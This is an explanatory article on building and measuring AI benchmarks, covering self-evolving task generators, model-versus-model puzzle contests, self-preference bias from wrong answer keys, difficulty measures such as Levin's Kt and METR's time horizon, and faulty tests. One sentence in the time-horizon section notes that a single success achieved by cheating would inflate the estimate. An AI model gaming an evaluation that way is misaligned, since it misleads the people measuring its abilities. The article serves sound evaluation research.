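For tasks with a single right answer, the scientist writes code to score the answers. For open-ended tasks, GPT-4o judges them. People surveyed considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores had an F1 score of 0.86 against human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were false passes. Agreement also dropped on tasks that people rated very difficult, which is a serious limitation for a benchmark meant to keep up with better models.

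One success that Lu and colleagues highlight illustrates the problem. GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from three views, which included a triangular top 3 units high and a total height of 5 units. It described a square pyramid standing on a flat base and gave it two contradictory heights, 3 units from base to apex and 5 units in total.

### Changing the solution first

The strongest successor for producing hard tasks is probably *BenchEvolver* (2026), because running code supplies its answer key and people reviewed the resulting benchmark. It starts with programming problems that models already solve and makes them harder in four steps:

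1. The author model changes the existing solution so that it needs a substantially different algorithm.
2. It writes a new problem and test inputs to fit the changed solution, then runs that solution to get the expected outputs.
3. The checker compares the solution with a brute-force solver, a program that simply tries every possibility. A model writes this solver from the problem text alone, so a disagreement reveals a mistake in the text or in one of the programs.
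4. Several models attempt the problem, which stays only if they do worse than on the original.

The order of the first two steps affects how many problems are valid. With GPT-5.4-mini as the author model, 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid when it wrote the problem text second, compared with 79.3% when it wrote the text first. Claude Opus 4.7 judged validity, so these figures depend on the accuracy of its judgments.

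The builders combined 64 new problems, all reviewed by people, with 27 difficult older ones. On this set, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 62.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowest at 27.5%. The new problems also cover more types of algorithm. Six expert programmers who reviewed 207 of the project's problems counted 30 categories, compared with 19 in the originals.

The low scores are partly a result of selection. The new versions were made from hard problems that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could nearly always solve, and each was kept only if those two models did worse on it. The result for GPT-5.5 is better evidence because that model wasn't used in the selection. Its score fell from 97.1% on the original hard problems to 62.3% on the new versions, so the new versions are harder. GPT-6 Astra came out three months later and isn't in the comparison.

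*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies the loop to agents that operate ordinary software, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. It uses recordings of several different agents so that one agent's peculiar mistakes don't determine the next tasks. A task enters the benchmark only if a program can check each new requirement.

### Contests between models

Two projects from 2026 compare AI models by having them set problems for each other. The mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior competed in the same way in 1535, when each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

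Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, had 18 models challenge one another with short Python functions. To solve a puzzle, a model must find an input for which the function returns "true". A very easy one might be

`f(x) = (1 < x < 8051) and (8051 % x == 0)`,

which asks for a number that divides 8051. Both 83 and 97 work. The author model must supply a solution of its own, and if that fails, its opponent gets the point. If the opponent solves the puzzle, the round is a draw. If the opponent fails, the author scores.

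The tournament produced 12,852 puzzles for about $2,400. The author's own solution was wrong for 28.2% of the puzzles, and the opponent solved 55.6%. Authors won a point on only about 16%. Models could see the history of the duel and learned from the results. Opponents solved the first puzzle in 594 of the 918 duels but the last in only 490.

Henniger and Poesia argue that such a contest can't saturate because a stronger model can always set harder puzzles. That holds for setting puzzles, but solving scores can still saturate. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of the valid puzzles it faced and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6%, which leaves almost no room to improve. The models differed mainly in setting puzzles. GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of the rounds in which it set the puzzle, and GPT-5.5 won 38.2%. This put GPT-5.4 well ahead overall, although GPT-5.5 does better on four of the five established benchmarks in the comparison.

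The ranking therefore largely measures how well a model can devise puzzles that other models can't solve. This is a skill, but the models best at it often relied on cryptography, where a message is easier to scramble than to recover, so failing such a puzzle is weak evidence about a model's general reasoning.

In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and attempted the other models' problems. A model's rating depends equally on how well it solves problems and how difficult its own problems are. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems and came first overall as a result, by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

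About 39% of the valid problems were no use for ranking because every other model solved them. In an experiment with four strong authors, asking them to revise a problem to make it harder raised the solvers' error rate from 9.5% to 25.0%.

The main evidence that the benchmark grows with its participants is weaker. At least one of the three previous best solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other models. But the paper reports 275 problems by the two newest models, and at 30 problems per model there would be only 60, so the 275 must include problems from outside the main run or be an error.

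### Can a model set a task it cannot solve?

A model can do this if it has an advantage while writing the task that it loses when solving it. The simplest advantage is to choose the answer first, for example by picking two large primes and asking for the factors of their product. *The Token Games* provides direct evidence. For 5% of the valid puzzles, or roughly 460, the opponent failed, and so did the model that wrote the puzzle when it tried again without its notes, even though it had earlier given a correct solution.

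Hidden information can also give the author model an advantage. Given a Wikipedia article, GPT-4 could ask about details it wouldn't have known otherwise. In *BenchEvolver*, the advantage comes from working on the solution first and using feedback from many attempts. Every author model scored lower on its own new problems than on the originals. The small model gpt-oss-20b started from problems it had solved five times out of five and produced 586 new ones that it solved only some of the time.

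A model can set a problem that nobody can solve, as long as a program can check the answer. For example, a short function can check a proposed counterexample to a conjecture. *The Token Games* excludes such puzzles by requiring the model that writes a puzzle to supply a working solution. Without that rule, nobody would know whether a task that no model solves is hard or impossible.

None of this works if the answer key is the author model's own answer. The model may still write a problem that is too hard for it to solve, but then the key is probably wrong, and a wrong key makes the benchmark mark correct answers as wrong. How far a builder can trust such problems therefore depends on where the answers come from.

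| Benchmark | Answer key | How independent it is of the author model |
|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | The puzzle's own function, run as code | Fully |
| BenchEvolver | The changed solution, run as code | Largely, because a second program checks it |
| AutoBencher, history | A hidden Wikipedia article | Largely, but the model may misread it |
| AutoBencher, mathematics | Python code written by the author model | Partly, because the code may not match the question |
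| Automated Capability Discovery, open-ended tasks | GPT-4o as judge | Not at all when GPT-4o also wrote the task |
| MathDuels | The author's answer, which another model may replace | Partly |

In *MathDuels*, GPT-5.4 reviews every problem that at least one solver gets wrong, and it can discard the problem or change the answer key. But GPT-5.4 is also the best solver in the contest, so it helps decide whether its own answers are right. If it makes the same mistake as a solver and as a reviewer, the procedure will not catch the mistake.

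Xu, Jin and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the review of 414 problems. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to keep or discard a problem 97.5% of the time. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.4 had discarded only 11 of the 570 problems. A reviewer that discarded nothing would have agreed with it about 98% of the time. Their agreement on answers is more informative. They chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept, and each was wrong on one of the two where they disagreed.

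### Do models score better on their own tasks?

Suppose model A writes 100 questions and an answer key in which ten answers are wrong. If it makes the same ten mistakes when it takes the test, it will score 100%. Model B, which answers every question correctly, will score 90%.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by having seven models write benchmarks and take both their own and one another's. To make easy and hard benchmarks comparable, it divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. It then compared this ratio on the model's own benchmark with the ratio on one written by people. On average, the ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score were 60%, an advantage of 0.103 would equal about six percentage points.

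They then separated three possible causes by changing one part of the benchmark at a time.

| Cause | Share in mathematics | Share in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of topics | 18% | 11% |
| Style of writing | 15% | 9% |

These shares are approximate, since the three effects add up to more than the total. The researchers also used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators when they measured the effect of topics. Still, wrong answer keys cause much more of the bias than the other two effects, so an independent key should remove most of it.

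Translation has no single right answer, so a model that both writes the texts and scores the translations has more influence on the results. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that wrote it ranked the translations. On average across the four languages, each model ranked itself first.

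The bias came from both writing the texts and scoring the translations. When an independent program did the scoring, all three models still did slightly better on their own texts, but the average advantage was much smaller for Gemini and Claude. One reason seems to be that models write repetitively in languages they know poorly. Gemini repeated the same phrases at least ten times in 22.3% of its texts, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than their rivals did. The bias was much weaker with chat prompts in English or Korean.

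A model might also have an advantage on tasks written by other models from the same company. Henniger and Poesia checked for this and found none. After adjusting for the strength of both models, a solver was only 0.5 percentage points more likely to solve a puzzle written by a model from its own company, a difference easily explained by chance. They check answers by running code, so no solver could benefit from a wrong answer key.

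The results of *BenchEvolver* suggest that an independent key may not remove all of the bias. On the original medium problems, GPT-5.4-mini scored 95.7% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.0%. On the new versions, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote, GPT-5.4-mini scored 59.3% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.1%. The selection used both models' failures, so it didn't obviously favour either. But there were only 35 new problems, and Gemini 3 Flash may be better at harder ones.

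Most proposed remedies spread the work over several models. Yuan and colleagues have the models that write the benchmarks pool their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions and compare answers before settling the answer key. They then combine the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the overall results. They report that this reduced the bias to almost zero and raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The method can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

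For translation, choosing the most varied of a model's texts reduced that model's advantage. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues also found that leading models ranked much weaker ones fairly consistently. The danger is greatest when a benchmark compares the model that wrote it with close rivals, and people tend to care most about those comparisons.

### Adding newly published tasks

Builders can also extend a benchmark with material that people publish for other reasons. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, LiveBench uses recent sources such as mathematics competitions and news articles, and SWE-rebench draws software-engineering tasks from GitHub. Each task has a date, so researchers can limit a test to tasks published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

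If the dates are right, the model can't have seen the published task or its solution in that data. The task may still closely resemble an older one. The company may also have trained the model further on newer material, and an agent with internet access can look up the solution.

This protection is also temporary. A problem from March is new to a model with a January cutoff but not to its successor with a June cutoff. Comparing the two models fairly requires problems published after June, and there may be few of those.

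Newer tasks aren't necessarily harder. *BenchEvolver* reports that leading models solve over 99% of the newest easy problems on LiveCodeBench and more than 90% on average across all difficulty levels. Contest organisers write the problems for human competitors, so they have no reason to make them harder each time AI improves.

Any benchmark that replaces its tasks needs a way to compare old and new scores. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes one way, used in a benchmark for agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The benchmark becomes harder only when the best agent solves more than 30% of it. That agent then attempts the new version, and the builders rescale the new results so that its score matches its old one.

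For example, if the best agent solved 36% of the old version and 27% of the new one, they would multiply scores on the new version by 36/27, or about 1.33. An agent that solved 30% of the new version would get 40% on the old scale. This assumes the change lowered every agent's score by the same proportion. If the best agent happened to do badly on the new tasks, the multiplier would be too high, and the error would carry over into every later version.

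## Setting and measuring difficulty

If benchmark builders could tell how hard a task is from the task itself, they could replace tasks without having to rescale scores. They could raise the generator's difficulty parameter by a known amount and compare scores directly from one year to the next.

One way to check a difficulty parameter is to plot a system's solve rate against it. If the parameter works, the solve rate starts near 100% and falls gradually towards 0%, and the setting at which it crosses 50% sums up the system's ability. If the rate drops from 100% to 0% between two neighbouring settings, the benchmark can't distinguish between systems that fail at that step.

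The solve rate also has to fall for the reason the builders intended. If a model fails a logic puzzle about 400 people because the clues no longer fit in its context window, the number of people is measuring how much the model can read, not how well it reasons. A plot of solve rate against number of people would look the same in both cases.

### The C-test

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleague Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998. It asks which letter comes next in a series, as many IQ tests do. A short program in a very simple programming language generates each series, and the difficulty comes from a quantity called Levin's Kt:

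Kt(*x*) = the smallest value of *ℓ*(*p*) + log₂ *τ*(*p*) among all programs *p* that print the series *x*.

Here *ℓ*(*p*) is the length of the program in bits and *τ*(*p*) is the number of steps it takes to run. If the best program for a series is 8 bits long and takes 16 steps, Kt is 8 + log₂ 16 = 12.

Kt measures how much work it takes to find the rule by brute force. Someone with no idea what the rule is could try every possible program, giving the shorter ones more time. In this example, the search would take at most about 2⁸ × 16 = 2¹² = 4,096 steps. Each additional bit of Kt doubles this maximum.

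As with the logic puzzles, each series must have only one reasonable answer. The C-test excludes the series a, b, b, c, c because two equally simple rules give different next letters. The next letter is c if the *n*th letter of the alphabet appears *n* times, but d if every letter after the first appears twice.

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a preliminary experiment in which people solved fewer series as Kt rose, and very few once the difficulty reached about 8. Their results also correlated with their IQ scores. This is good evidence that the scale works for people, at least for letter series.

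A high score on an ordinary IQ test is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) describes a small program that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003, which scored relatively well on many IQ tests. According to *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), the program relied on preset rules for common kinds of series. It therefore didn't need the general ability that people need to answer the same hard questions.

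*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions the criticism that the C-test is static, since the person or machine taking it never has to choose actions that affect what happens next. In the C-test, the program that generates a letter series is also the solution, so one number describes the complexity of both. Extending the test to interactive tasks is difficult because the two can differ. Hernández-Orallo points out that a very complex environment can have a very simple solution, such as a maze with thousands of walls and an exit straight ahead. He argues that difficulty should depend on the complexity of the solution, not the complexity of the task.

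### Measuring difficulty with a language model

Kt also depends on the machine that runs the programs. The C-test's simple language contains no knowledge of the world. The series H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N gives the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. A chemist can describe that rule in a few words, but a program in the C-test's language would have to list the letters.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) therefore replaces the simple machine with a small language model, and the program with a hint in ordinary English, such as "chemical elements". The hint's length in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to those words after reading the series, so a hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. If the model then needs 1,024 tokens to work out the continuation, that adds log₂ 1,024, or another 10, for a total difficulty of 20.

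Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 series for the new test, C-test ONE. Repeated runs of the rule gave consistent results for 107. With Qwen3-14B as the small model, 71 of these had no rival rule of similar complexity, and for 51 the builders found a hint that let Qwen continue the series correctly. The 12 models taking the test didn't see the hints, so a series that Qwen could continue with a hint can still be too hard for much stronger models.

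Across the 51 series, difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, the fitted solve rate dropped below one third at 190 bits. The hardest series measured 380 bits, so better models could still score higher, although few series lie between 190 and 380 bits.

The result supports the general approach more than the exact formula, since leaving out the running time gave almost the same correlation, −0.78. The scale also changes with the small model, so a difficulty of 190 bits means little unless the reader knows which model was used to measure it. GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate fell below one third at 178 bits on the scale set with Microsoft's Phi-4 and at 283 bits on the one set with Qwen3-8B, though the second figure lies beyond the hardest series that Qwen3-8B could certify.

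### NP-complete problems

Other builders use problems from the theory of computation that are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. No known method for the problems called NP-complete stays fast in every case as the problem grows. One example is finding a round trip through a set of cities that is shorter than a given length.

In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, NPPC, with generators for 25 such problems. Every generated task has at least one solution, and a program checks the model's answer. The researchers defined ten difficulty levels by hand, setting parameters such as the size of a graph. They tested ten models on 12 of the problems, with 90 tasks per level.

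Success rates fell as the difficulty level rose. On 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, the rates of most models accessed through online services dropped from at least 80% to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1's rate declined most slowly but still ended at 15% or less.

These levels are tied to the models of early 2025. Yang, Wang and colleagues used test results to calibrate them so that level 1 would mean a success rate above 90% and level 10 one below 10%. They say the calibration did not influence how the problems were generated. But they stopped making one problem harder because all but one of the models were already doing badly on it, so the results helped determine where that problem's scale ended.

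The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still solved more than half of the level-10 tasks on that problem, which involves combining many strings of letters into one short string that contains them all. Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute Claude's success to its handling of long texts, since the prompts at level 10 were extremely long. If they are right, the difficulty parameter partly measured how well models handle long texts. Length also affected the results of a smaller model, QwQ-32B, which often reached a 7,500-token limit before it could write an answer.

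NPPC has no common scale across problems either. Level 6 of a packing problem may be much harder than level 6 of a routing problem, and the ranking of the models changes from one problem to another. Complexity theory can't supply a scale because it describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with problem size, not how hard a particular small task is. DeepSeek-R1 failed a task on a graph of 40 nodes, which an ordinary solver can handle almost instantly. The models had no tools, so NPPC measured how well they could search by writing out their reasoning.

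### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles of increasing size to argue, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, have a fundamental limit. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the standard model DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini.

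One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, has to move from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then

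M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks needs 1,023 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, taking people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked their moves.

Shojaee and colleagues found that the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

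*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, argued that the experiment confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. Its main objections were that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, that the models may have stopped because they recognised the limits on their output, and that the automatic scoring didn't account for impossible puzzles. The acknowledgements credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

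#### Long answers from short rules

The objection about length is correct. The number of disks and the number of checkers have very different effects on the shortest solution:

| Size *n* | Moves with *n* disks | Moves with *n* checkers of each colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 168 |

The same rule solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. Each extra disk doubles the length of the written answer but adds only about one bit by Levin's measure, because the same short program runs for twice as long.

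Long answers also magnify small error rates, as MirrorCode's long lists of tests do. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve the puzzle 97% of the time with five disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its reliability per move is the same in all three cases, even though the falling success rate looks like a collapse of reasoning. Such errors are a weakness for anyone who needs a thousand correct steps, but they don't show that the model has failed to understand the rule.

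The limit of 64,000 tokens rules out a full list of moves for puzzles with thirteen or more disks, but it can't by itself explain failures with ten disks unless the model writes out the moves several times before answering. If a move takes about ten tokens to write down, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, twelve need about 41,000, and thirteen need about 82,000.

#### River crossings without a solution

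In the river puzzle, *n* actors and their *n* talent agents must cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for larger groups.

A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across. Whenever there are talent agents on both banks, each bank must hold as many actors as talent agents. To keep the numbers equal, the boat can then only take one actor and one talent agent across, and it must bring such a pair back, so the group makes no net progress. The group can only progress by moving several talent agents at once, up to three at the beginning and up to three at the end. One talent agent has to return in between, so at most 3 − 1 + 3 = 5 talent agents can cross.

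A model that fails to solve a river crossing with six pairs has therefore done nothing wrong, and its score on such puzzles doesn't measure its reasoning. The error doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution for any number of disks.

#### What remains of the claim

NPPC also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and all its tasks have solutions. Success again fell to a low level on most problems, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 again wrote more at first as the tasks got harder, then less. In some failed attempts, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that checking every case would take too long, or that it would make an educated guess. Impossible puzzles therefore don't fully explain the tendency to give up.

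But stopping early doesn't prove that a model couldn't have continued. The reply suggests allowing other forms of solution, for example a program that prints the moves. This would remove the problem of length, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so the model might recall the program. Neither format is a good test of whether a model can invent a procedure, because a list of moves tests whether it can follow one reliably and a program tests whether it can recall one.

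The models in the dispute are also old by now. On C-test ONE, newer models still fail more often as difficulty rises, but the decline comes at higher difficulty. The fitted solve rate drops below one third at 105 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at 190 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol. With tools, models can sustain much longer chains of work, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it spent 14 hours rebuilding gotree. An agent that can run code needs only a few lines to solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the number of disks barely affects how hard the puzzle is for it.

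### Lines of code

MirrorCode's difficulty parameter is program size, usually measured in lines of source code. Researchers have long used this measure loosely. Alpernas, Feldman and Peleg observe in *The Wonderful Wizard of LoC* that papers report line counts sometimes to show that a problem is hard and sometimes to show that it is easy.

In Clark's figures for MirrorCode, the column-selecting command qsv_select has 87,000 lines of code, more than Pkl, an entire configuration language. Most of those lines probably belong to the rest of the command's toolkit, so a task with a large source doesn't necessarily need a large solution.

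The size score that ProgramBench and ProgramGym use would have the same problem. A program with 87,000 lines and 11 libraries scores 4.9 + 1.1 − 2 = 4.0, just enough for the hardest category. A better count would include only the code that runs during the tests, which builders can record the same way they measure line coverage. That would remove most of the irrelevant code, but it would still miss the libraries the agent has to replace.

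Even an accurate count wouldn't measure how much of a program's behaviour an agent must find out for itself, which can differ greatly between programs of the same length. On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski named CommonMark, a set of rules for turning lightly marked-up text into web pages, as the hardest task that AI could definitely do at the time. Its reference program is about as long as gotree, but CommonMark has a formal specification, so the agent has less to discover by experiment.

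### Human working time

Measuring difficulty by human working time avoids some of these problems. An engineer who rebuilt qsv_select would spend time only on what the task requires, including any missing libraries. Working time can also be used to compare different kinds of work, such as fixing a bug and training a small AI model.

MirrorCode, however, has no measurements of how long its tasks take human engineers. Adamczewski said on the podcast that the figures were "guesses" and that the team had no data. He called his estimate of several weeks for CommonMark extremely speculative. Epoch AI likewise says only that it believes gotree would take 2 to 17 weeks. Timing even a few engineers would be expensive, but it would show whether the guesses are roughly right.

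Like the length of an answer, the time a task takes can be a misleading measure of difficulty. At one move per second, a person would need about 17 minutes to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks and about 12 days with twenty. The twenty-disk puzzle takes far longer but requires no new idea.

#### METR's time horizon

METR uses human time to describe what an AI system can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. The method fits this curve to the model's successes and failures:

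*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms of the times, going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty.

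Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. With natural logarithms, the curve fits both results exactly if *β* is 1 and *h* is 60 minutes. When *β* is 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*), so the results are easy to check:

| Human time *t* | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60/75 = 80% |
| 1 hour | 60/120 = 50% |
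| 4 hours | 60/300 = 20% |
| 8 hours | 60/540 = 11% |

A model with a time horizon of one hour fails half of the one-hour tasks and one in five of the 15-minute ones, so it can't do everything a person does in an hour. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works.

The estimate becomes unreliable if there are few tasks near or above the horizon. Suppose a strong model solves almost everything shorter than a day, and the only longer tasks are four that take people 16 hours each. For simplicity, keep *β* at 1 and use only these four results:

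| Tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 5.3 hours |
| 2 of 4 | 16 hours |
| 3 of 4 | 48 hours |
| 4 of 4 | No upper limit |

One additional success triples the estimate, from 16 hours to 48. With 40 such tasks, going from 20 successes to 21 would raise it only to 17.7 hours. The full method also uses the results on shorter tasks, which makes the estimate more stable, but if the model solves nearly all of those tasks, they provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50%. A single success achieved by cheating would raise the estimate just as much as a legitimate one.

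Long tasks such as MirrorCode's could fill this gap, but only if there are reliable estimates of how long they take humans. If a model rebuilt programs like gotree half the time, its time horizon on such work would be between 2 and 17 weeks. Running the model more times wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate of human completion time.

### Estimating difficulty from results

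Educational testers have a method that requires neither human times nor a theory of what makes a task hard. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each system together, from a table of which systems solved which tasks. A common version assumes that

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* indicates how sharply the task separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values that make the observed results most likely. The curve has the same shape as METR's, with *θ* in place of log *h* and *b* in place of log *t*. In METR's method, however, people's working time sets the difficulty in advance.

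For example, suppose that two models have abilities of 0 and 2 and that *a* is 1. If the weaker model solves a task in 12% of attempts and the stronger one in 50%, the task's difficulty is 2. A task that they solve in 27% and 73% of attempts has a difficulty of 1. Only the differences between these numbers matter, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the expected solve rates the same.

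Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, uses item response theory to derive task difficulty from models' results. Hernández-Orallo compared the index with his own test, which derives difficulty from the tasks themselves, and found a correlation of 0.76 across the ten models that both covered. Despite the different methods, models that score higher on one measure tend to score higher on the other.

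He objects that item response theory can't give a task's difficulty before anyone has solved it. If every system fails, we know only that the task's difficulty exceeds their abilities, so any sufficiently high value of *b* fits the results. This is a serious drawback for a benchmark meant to stay ahead of AI systems.

A generator partly solves this problem because its builders can estimate *b* at settings where current systems sometimes succeed, measure how it rises with the difficulty parameter, and extrapolate to higher settings. This extrapolation fails if a new obstacle appears there, such as a task that fills the context window or a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution. The on-the-fly exams for people needed a similar prediction.

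The results can also show that a difficulty parameter has little effect, as when *b* barely changes as programs get longer. If strong systems fail a task more often than weak ones, the estimate of *a* turns negative, which is a reason to check the answer key.

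## Faulty tasks: wrong answer keys, thin tests and impossible problems

A task that every system fails may be very hard, or it may be faulty. A wrong answer key or badly chosen tests can accept a wrong solution (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). Some tasks, like the river crossings for six pairs, have no solution, so every attempt fails.

### Where faults come from

| Fault | Usual effect | Where it is most likely |
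|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | False fails, and false passes for systems that make the same mistake | Answers that a person or an AI model wrote without an independent check |
| Thin tests, which miss some mistakes | False passes | Programming tasks of every origin |
| Overly strict tests, which demand one particular solution | False fails | Tests that developers wrote for their own version of the code |
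| Missing information, or no solution | Nobody passes, except by luck or memory | Automatically chosen software, and puzzles that nobody checked for a solution |
| Unstable output, such as dates or random order | False fails that come and go | Existing software and live websites |

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks written by people, contained a typical wrong key. One task asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The reference solution rejected a date if this condition was true:

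`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

The author wanted to reject impossible days in the four months that have 30 days. But Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the condition rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, about one for every nine tasks.

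The date mistake did little harm at first because none of the original tests exposed it. But a generator that ran this solution to get its answers would have stored a wrong one for every date it tried that fell on the 31st. The main risk for puzzle and template generators is that one bug can spoil thousands of tasks, though isolated errors are rare.

MirrorCode's answer keys can't be wrong in this way, but a reference program's output can still vary between computers. An engineer who had tried some MirrorCode tasks by hand said in an online discussion that decimal rounding and the system's language settings can cause these differences. The engineer didn't think any of those attempts had passed every test.

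Tasks that depend on live websites can also break after release. OSWorld tests agents that operate an ordinary computer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This made one agent's score on the Chrome tasks 28 percentage points too low.

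### How scoring errors change a solve rate

Let *p* be the share of attempts that are really right, *a* the chance that a wrong solution passes, and *b* the chance that a right one fails. The observed score is then

*s* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The two errors partly cancel out, so the score looks nearly right even though the scoring is wrong for 15% of the attempts. With the same error rates, other systems would score as follows:

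| Really right | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 80% |

False passes matter most for weak systems, which produce many wrong solutions. As AI improves, false fails matter more, so a fault that hardly affected a benchmark's early scores can become its main problem. Both kinds of error also shrink the measured differences between systems. A true gap of 10 points is measured as 7 points, because *p* is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.7.

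Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the score with *p* = (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). Estimating those rates takes a careful review of both passed and failed attempts. They may also differ between systems, since a stronger system's mistakes may be subtler and more likely to get past the tests.

The formula treats errors as evenly spread over the tasks, but many faults affect the same tasks every time. If 30% of tasks are impossible, no system can score above 70%, and one that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 63%. Someone who doesn't know about the faults might conclude that AI progress has stalled.

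Repeated attempts can help distinguish random failures from tasks that always fail. If a correct solution failed at random 30% of the time, a system that always solved the task correctly would pass at least once in three attempts on about 97% of tasks. If the same 30% of tasks always failed, its pass rate would stay at 70% however many attempts it made.

### Small errors under a 100% rule

The strict pass rule of MirrorCode and ProgramBench also magnifies small errors in the scoring. Suppose that a perfect program has a 0.05% chance of failing each of 2,000 tests because of some instability in the scoring. If the failures are independent, its chance of passing them all is

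0.9995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The scoring is right on 99.95% of individual tests, but it rejects 63% of perfect programs.

As with bugs in a program, these failures are rarely independent. If a computer is set to the wrong time zone, for example, every test that prints a local time may fail together. Suppose the 2,000 tests fall into 20 groups of 100, and each group has a 0.05% chance of failing as a whole. The average test fails just as often as before, but a perfect program now passes every test 99% of the time. Builders therefore can't work out how many attempts they are scoring wrongly from the average failure rate of single tests alone.

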